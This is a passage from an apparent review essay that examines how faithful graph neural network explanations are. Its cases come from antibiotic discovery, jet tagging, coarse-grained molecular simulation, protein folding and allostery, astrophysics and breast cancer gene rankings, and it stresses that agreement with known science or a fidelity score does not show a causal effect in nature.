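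The experiments show less about the explanations. The network received no information about how antibiotics work, and the finding about the membrane came from the laboratory. The rationale also rests on the network's scores for partial molecules, which may not show what the network used to score the whole molecule. To establish that the substructure causes the activity, chemists would have to keep the substructure while varying the rest of the molecule, and then alter the substructure while keeping the rest.

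The contribution of the rationales is also hard to separate from that of the predictions. Testing showed that the approach substantially raised the rate of true discoveries, and Lynn Silver, an outside expert whom *Nature* asked for comment, thought it might well improve on random screening. But a comparison with random screening evaluates the predictions and rationales together. To isolate the effect of the rationales, one has to compare compounds that share a rationale with compounds that the same network scored just as highly for other reasons.

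The rationales were of practical use whether or not they were faithful. A chemist has no obvious place to start with a list of 3,646 promising molecules, but grouping them by shared substructure yields candidate classes that a laboratory can examine one at a time. An unfaithful rationale would have wasted the team's time, but laboratory tests would have kept the team from mistaking an inactive molecule for an antibiotic.

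## What explanations have shown in physics, materials science and biology

A chemist who doubts an explanation can make another molecule and measure it. Particle physicists can compare an explanation with a theory that predicts where the evidence should lie, and researchers who simulate molecules can compare it with simpler energy models. Biologists who study genes and proteins rarely have such a theory or model, and they often can't be sure that the graph is correct.

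### Jets and the theory of the strong force

When protons collide at the Large Hadron Collider, the quarks and gluons that fly out turn into narrow sprays of particles called jets. Patel and Ganguly (2026), in *Explainable AI for Jet Tagging*, explained the predictions of networks that identify which particle started a simulated jet. An ordinary jet comes from one light quark or gluon. The other jets in the study come from a Higgs boson that decays into two charm quarks or a top quark that decays into three quarks.

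Software reconstructs a jet as a series of splittings, in which one branch becomes two, and each splitting is a node of the graph. Its position in the Lund jet plane depends on the angle Δ between the two branches and on $k_T = z\,p_T\,\Delta$, where $p_T$ is the momentum across the beam and *z* is the softer branch's share of it. For small angles, the mass *m* released in a splitting follows from

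$$m^2 \approx z(1-z)\,p_T^2\,\Delta^2.$$

If a Higgs boson (mass 125 GeV) splits evenly (*z* = ½), then $k_T$ equals *m* and ln $k_T$ is about 4.8, whatever the jet's momentum. An explainer that identifies the Higgs decay should therefore assign most weight near that value.

For the Particle Transformer, a network in which every splitting attends to every other, GNNShap's importance scores for Higgs jets agreed with theory, peaking at ln $k_T$ between 4 and 6. GNNExplainer and Grad-CAM spread their scores over the whole plane, including splittings with low $k_T$. Agreement with theory makes GNNShap's map more plausible, but the other two may be more faithful if the network does use the low-$k_T$ splittings. This would matter in practice because simulations only approximate that region, and a network could learn errors from the approximation. Patel and Ganguly used a single simulation and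 name comparing two simulation programs as the most important next step.

The same formula casts doubt on their reading of the top-quark map. They attribute importance at ln(*R*/Δ) of 3 to 4 to the top quark's decay into a W boson and a bottom quark, and importance at 4 to 5 to the W boson's decay. With a jet radius *R* of 0.8, the angles Δ are all below 0.04. Since the jets have a $p_T$ of at most 1,000 GeV and *z*(1 − *z*) is at most ¼, a splitting at these angles can have a mass of at most 20 GeV. The W boson has a mass of 80 GeV and the top quark 173 GeV, so neither decay can appear at these angles.

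The tests of necessity (Fid+) and sufficiency (Fid−) gave a clearer result. With GNNShap and the Particle Transformer, Fid+ was close to 1 and Fid− close to 0 for Higgs and top jets, while both were close to 0 for ordinary jets. Patel and Ganguly explain that the network recognizes an ordinary jet by the absence of a hard splitting, so no small set of edges is necessary. This explanation is sensible but would be stronger with a control. They propose removing random sets of edges of the same size but leave that to future work.

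They also compared the explanations with quantities that physicists designed by hand. One of these, τ₃₂, is low when three cores describe a jet much better than two, as in top jets. For each jet they averaged a feature of the splittings, weighted by importance:

$$\bar F = \frac{\sum_j w_j F_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

They then correlated this average with τ₃₂ across jets. The table gives the correlations for ln $k_T$ in top jets. LundNet and ParticleNet are message-passing networks.

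| Network | GNNExplainer | GNNShap | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| LundNet | 0.01 | −0.42 | −0.14 |
| ParticleNet | 0.00 | −0.09 | −0.47 |
| Particle Transformer | −0.16 | −0.57 | 0.04 |

Patel and Ganguly conclude that the best explainer depends on the network and that the networks have rediscovered the hand-designed quantities. Testing the second conclusion requires comparing the explainers' weighted averages with averages that use equal weights. The equal-weight average of ln $k_T$ over all splittings in a jet may correlate with τ₃₂ without any network, since both describe the same jet. For ordinary jets, GNNExplainer's weighted average of ln Δ had a correlation of 0.55 to 0.59 with C₂, another hand-designed quantity, in all three networks. C₂ depends on angles by definition, so nearly equal weights could produce that correlation.

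Their boldest claim is that the Particle Transformer has learned something close to τ₂₁, the corresponding quantity for two cores. The evidence given in the text is correlations of 0.65 and 0.63 for Higgs jets, but the paper's table lists −0.36 for both. The higher figures appear in a different table, which shows how well GNNExplainer and GNNShap agree. Even a correlation of 0.65 would account for only 42% of the variance.

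Another check used the direction of a splitting around the jet's axis, which should carry no information. Most of its correlations with the hand-designed quantities were near zero, although a few reached 0.40 or more. But these quantities don't depend on that direction, so the check would probably succeed even with arbitrary weights.

### Splitting a learned energy into pairs and triplets

In a traditional molecular simulation, the energy is a sum of terms that a physicist can examine one by one, such as the attraction between two atoms at a given distance. A GNN can predict the energy more accurately, but it returns only the total. In *Peering inside the black box by learning the relevance of many-body functions*, Bonneau, Lederer and colleagues (2025) used GNN-LRP to recover separate terms. Their models are coarse-grained, with each bead representing a group of atoms. Leaving out atoms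 makes the remaining interactions more complicated, so terms for three or more beads can become important.

GNN-LRP gives a relevance to every walk through the network. To get the contribution of a set of beads *S*, Bonneau and colleagues add up all walks that visit exactly those beads:

$$R_S = \sum_{W \text{ visits exactly } S} R_W$$

In a three-layer network, a walk is a sequence of four beads, possibly with repeats. If three beads are all neighbors of one another, each pair has 14 walks that visit both of its beads but not the third, and 36 walks visit all three. A negative total means that the interaction lowers the energy and stabilizes the arrangement.

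They first tested the method on liquid methane and liquid water, with one bead per molecule and two different networks for each liquid. Pair contributions were strongly positive at very short distances, as they should be for molecules that can't overlap, and water had a stabilizing dip at the distance of the nearest neighbors. The contributions also fell to zero at long distances, but this is weak evidence because the networks' design forces it.

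Triplet contributions were close to zero in methane but substantial in water. The most stabilizing triplets in water had angles of 50 to 60 degrees, which occur when a water molecule sits in a gap of the tetrahedral arrangement that hydrogen bonds create. Both networks showed this pattern.

Bonneau and colleagues also checked the explanations without using the explainer, by fitting a model with pair terms only. This model reproduced the structure of methane but got the angles in water wrong, which confirms what the explanations suggested, that water needs terms beyond pairs and methane doesn't. Together with the agreement between the two networks, this result is good evidence that the networks learned the right kind of interaction, though it doesn't verify individual relevance scores.

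The explanations also showed that one methane network had wrongly learned that certain triplets are stabilizing even when two of the molecules are only 3.15 ångströms apart, where repulsion should dominate. Such triplets were very rare in the training data, and the error was too small to show up in the simulated structure of the liquid. The other network didn't have this error.

An older way to split an energy into terms is to run the model on isolated pairs and triplets of molecules, but for these networks the terms were noisy and uninformative. This is to be expected, because the networks were trained on a dense liquid and isolated molecules fall outside that training distribution. GNN-LRP avoids the problem by explaining the network's output for the whole liquid.

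The scores don't add up to the energy, because the networks use a smooth nonlinear function for which the propagation rule is only approximate, so Bonneau and colleagues report them without energy units. The scores also depend on how walks are grouped, because a single score for a triplet combines walks that stay at one bead for a step with walks that always move on. An earlier version of the work, *Peering inside the black box* (Bonneau, Lederer and colleagues, 2024), separated the two. In water, the first kind was mostly destabilizing and depended mainly on distance, while the second was stabilizing and depended on the angle.

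### A protein and its mutations

The last system in the study was NTL9, a protein fragment of 39 amino acids, each represented by one bead. In the folded protein, the stabilizing pairs mostly matched contacts inside its helix and sheets. NTL9 can fold along two routes, and the relevance scores showed which sheet was still badly formed on each, in agreement with earlier simulations. One pair that was destabilizing in the network, a valine and a glutamate, is also repulsive in Martini 3, a widely used coarse-grained model.

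Bonneau and colleagues then changed single amino acids in the input and recalculated the scores. In these calculations, replacing leucine 30 with the larger phenylalanine destabilized the whole helix. Replacing isoleucine 4 with the polar asparagine weakened the contacts between that position and its water-repelling neighbors. Laboratory experiments had already shown that both positions matter for stability.

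These results agree with known biochemistry, but they are not predictions that an experiment could have refuted. The mutations were at positions already known to matter, and the comparison was qualitative. A harder test would be to calculate scores for many mutations, including harmless ones, and check whether the scores rank them by their measured effect on stability. This would also show whether a network trained on NTL9 is reliable on altered versions of the protein. Bonneau and colleagues chose well-studied systems to validate the method before anyone uses it on unknown ones.

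### Why crystals need a different test

Removing an atom is an even cruder test for a crystal than for a molecule. A crystal graph usually contains one unit cell, which repeats in all directions. The standard cell of table salt has four sodium and four chlorine atoms, so deleting one sodium node removes a quarter of the crystal's sodium. Replacing the atom with another element keeps the structure intact, and a quantum-mechanical simulation can calculate the new material's properties. If an explainer gives a site a high score for raising a predicted property, researchers can compare substitutions there with substitutions at low-scoring sites.

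An explanation that merely agrees with known materials science is weaker evidence, because the network may rely on proxies like those in *Clever Materials*.

### Are graph networks in astrophysics easier to interpret?

Jespersen (2026), in *Graph Neural Networks for Astrophysics and Cosmology*, argues that GNNs are more interpretable than other deep-learning architectures, mainly because the messages between objects resemble forces. For example, Lemos and colleagues trained a GNN on thirty years of positions of the Sun, planets and large moons. They then fitted equations to its messages and recovered Newton's law of gravitation and the masses of the bodies.

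This result is impressive, but it doesn't show that GNNs are more interpretable than other architectures in general. Cranmer and colleagues could read laws from the messages only after restricting them during training, and physicists could recognize Newton's law because they already knew it. Testing the general claim would require training different architectures to the same accuracy and comparing how faithful their explanations are. The jet study comes closest to this, and it found the strongest correlations with known physics in the Particle Transformer, not in the two message-passing networks. But it lacks the equal-weights control, so it doesn't settle the question either. Jespersen also treats a transformer as a GNN on a graph where every node is joined to every other, which makes it harder to compare transformers and GNNs as separate architectures.

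Some of the most useful evidence in the review comes from retraining networks instead of explaining them. Wu and colleagues trained networks to predict the stellar mass of simulated galaxies from graphs that joined objects within a chosen distance, and varied that distance. The error was still falling at 10 megaparsecs (about 33 million light-years), the largest distance they tried, so surroundings on that scale contain information about a galaxy's stellar mass. This finding is about the simulated universe and doesn't show which neighbors a given network used for a given galaxy.

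Explanations in this field also mostly concern simulations. Jespersen cites roughly sixty analyses, and only one in six of those outside instrumentation includes real observations. Even a perfectly faithful explanation may therefore reveal how a simulation program forms galaxies, which may differ from how they form in nature. Testing a network on other simulations helps show whether it depends on the details of one program. De Santi and colleagues trained a GNN on one set of simulated galaxies to infer how much matter the universe contains. It remained accurate on several sets that model galaxy formation differently, so it is unlikely to depend on such details.

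### Genes on an uncertain graph

Chemists can be fairly sure which atoms share a bond, but the edges in a protein network are less certain. An edge may mean that two proteins touch, that they belong to the same process, or that a database lists some other link between them. Edges can be missing or wrong, and studies usually use the same graph for every patient. Jespersen warns that the graph is such a strong assumption that a wrong one can cause errors in a network, and it can cause errors in an explanation in the same way.

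Higgins, Laponogov and colleagues tested four explainers on small artificial graphs and then on breast cancer data (*Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs*, May 2026). The artificial graphs had signals in one node, in a hub and its neighbors, in a connected group of nodes (a pathway) or in a chain of nodes (a cascade). The table shows the share of total attribution that fell on the correct nodes or, for the single-node signal, how often the explainer ranked that node first.

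| Signal | Saliency | Integrated gradients | LRP | GNNExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single node (ranked first) | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Hub and neighbors | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Pathway | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Cascade | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.49 |

In the last two tests, 5 of the 12 nodes were correct, so equal scores for all nodes would have given 0.42. Saliency and GNNExplainer did little better. But the other two methods' scores grow with the size of the input, which gave them an advantage unrelated to the network. In the hub test, the hub's neighbors had values around 2 or −2, while the background nodes averaged about 0.24 in absolute value. Even if the network were equally sensitive to all nodes, these methods would score the neighbors about eight times as high. Also, the correct nodes all changed with the label, so a network could have relied on only some of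 them.

For the real data, Higgins and colleagues combined the gene activity of 1,222 breast tissue samples with STRING, a database of protein associations, and trained a GNN to recognize cancer. Its balanced accuracy was 89.7%. They examined the attribution around TP53, BRCA1, ESR1 and MYC, four genes with well-known roles in cancer.

Integrated gradients gave the neighborhoods of these genes 4 to 11 times as much attribution as the background. Yet when all genes were ranked, it scored only about 0.3 at placing the neighborhoods above other genes, where 0.5 is chance. Both can be true if a few neighbors receive very high attribution and most receive very little. LRP and GNNExplainer also scored below chance, at about 0.4, and only saliency scored above it, at about 0.6.

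The finding in the paper's title is that attribution is low at the central gene, peaks among its direct neighbors and then declines. For BRCA1, integrated gradients gave 0 at the gene itself, 0.047 one step away and 0.022 two steps away. It also gave exactly 0 at the other three genes, which suggests that the zeros come from the input data. Methods that multiply by the input, such as integrated gradients, give 0 to any gene whose input value is 0, for example because its measurement is missing. Saliency doesn't multiply by the input, and it gave TP53 and ESR1 clearly nonzero scores. Checking the four genes' input values would show whether the pattern comes from biology or from the data table.

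### Ranking genes by the pattern they suggested

Higgins and colleagues turned this pattern into a score, searched the whole protein network for genes that fit it and combined the rankings from several explainers. After tuning, the combined ranking placed TP53 5th, MYC 54th, ESR1 70th and BRCA1 72nd among thousands of genes. These ranks are much weaker evidence than they seem, because the pattern came from the same four genes, which were also used to judge the tuned weights. A fair test would use cancer genes that were not used to design the score.

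The ranking may also favor well-studied genes, which tend to have more recorded associations. The tuned ranking had a correlation of 0.79 with the number of partners, compared with 0.72 for integrated gradients alone. Higgins and colleagues point out that a linear model attributes only 2.3% of the variance in the combined score to this number, and that the four genes kept high ranks after they subtracted that part. But researchers would use the ranks, not the scores, to choose genes for study, and subtracting a linear effect does not remove any nonlinear dependence.

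The explainers also disagreed about the biology. The table lists the processes that were most common among each method's 100 highest-ranked genes.

| Method | Typical processes |
|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | Protein production |
| Saliency | Signaling between nerve cells |
| LRP | Breakdown of foreign substances, oxidation |
| GNNExplainer | No consistent pattern |
| Combined rankings | Immune signaling, growth signals such as ERBB2 and MAPK |

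All of these lists describe the same trained network. Higgins and colleagues prefer the combined ranking because its processes fit breast cancer best, which makes it plausible but doesn't show that it is faithful to the network. If the network recognizes tumors by their high protein production, integrated gradients gave the more faithful answer. Higgins and colleagues did no laboratory test, and they describe the new candidates as hypotheses that need independent validation.

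### Contacts that carry a signal through a protein

When a molecule binds to one part of a protein, a distant part can change shape. Biologists call this allostery and want to know which contacts between amino acids pass the effect along. In *AlloPool is a deep learning framework that infers protein allostery from molecular dynamics simulations*, Marfoglia, Pedraza-Joya and colleagues (2026) present a GNN that learns from simulations of a moving protein and removes contacts step by step until a minimal network remains. These contacts can change over time, so the explanation can show when a contact matters as well as where it is.

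The validation covered binding domains, proteins that sense mechanical force, signaling receptors and enzymes. AlloPool reconstructed the simulated motion better than existing machine-learning methods, which indicates the contacts it keeps contain enough information to describe the motion. This tests sufficiency but doesn't show that the protein needs those contacts, because a signal may have two parallel routes and AlloPool may keep only one, as with the two atoms of the OR network.

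Marfoglia and colleagues also report that AlloPool predicts the effects of mutations, ligands and mechanical forces. Such predictions are a better test of allostery because they concern what happens when something in the protein changes. Agreement with a new simulation supports a claim only about the simulated protein, so claims about the real protein need to be checked against measurements.

### From the model to the organism

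Even a completely faithful explanation of a disease model can highlight a gene that has no effect on the disease. Suppose gene G causes a disease and also switches on gene M, which is harmless. G and M are then active in the same patients. A network that uses only M predicts the disease perfectly, and a faithful explainer highlights M.

| Change | Network's output | Disease |
|---|---|---|
| Set M to 0 in the input data | Falls from 1 to 0 | Unchanged |
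| Silence M in the patient | Falls from 1 to 0 | Unchanged |
| Silence G in the patient | Falls from 1 to 0 | Disappears |

Gene M has a necessity of 1 and is sufficient for the prediction, so every fidelity score is perfect, but a drug against M would still be useless. Genes G and M never differ in the data, so detecting the problem requires an experiment that changes one gene and leaves the other alone.

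Many genes change their activity in tumors, and some of these changes are consequences of the cancer rather than causes. Such changes can be excellent evidence that a sample contains cancer but poor targets for treatment. Training a network to recognize tumors does not make it rely more on causes than on consequences.

Causal language can easily hide the difference between what affects a network's output and what happens in nature. Patel and Ganguly write that Shapley values assign the prediction to the "most causally responsible edges". This can be true of the network's output, which changes when an edge is removed, but it doesn't describe what happened in the collision. The confusion does little harm in their case because the simulation records which particle started each jet. In biology, calling a gene a "driver" can lead a laboratory to study the wrong target, so the word should be reserved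 for genes tested by intervention.

A laboratory could test the ranking by Higgins and colleagues this way. It would silence a set of highly ranked genes in some breast cancer cells and, in others, a set of low-ranked genes with as many interaction partners and similar activity. If both groups of cells grow equally slowly, the explanation has added nothing to what the protein network already showed. If silencing the highly ranked genes slows growth more, the ranking is useful for finding causes, although each gene still needs its own experiment.
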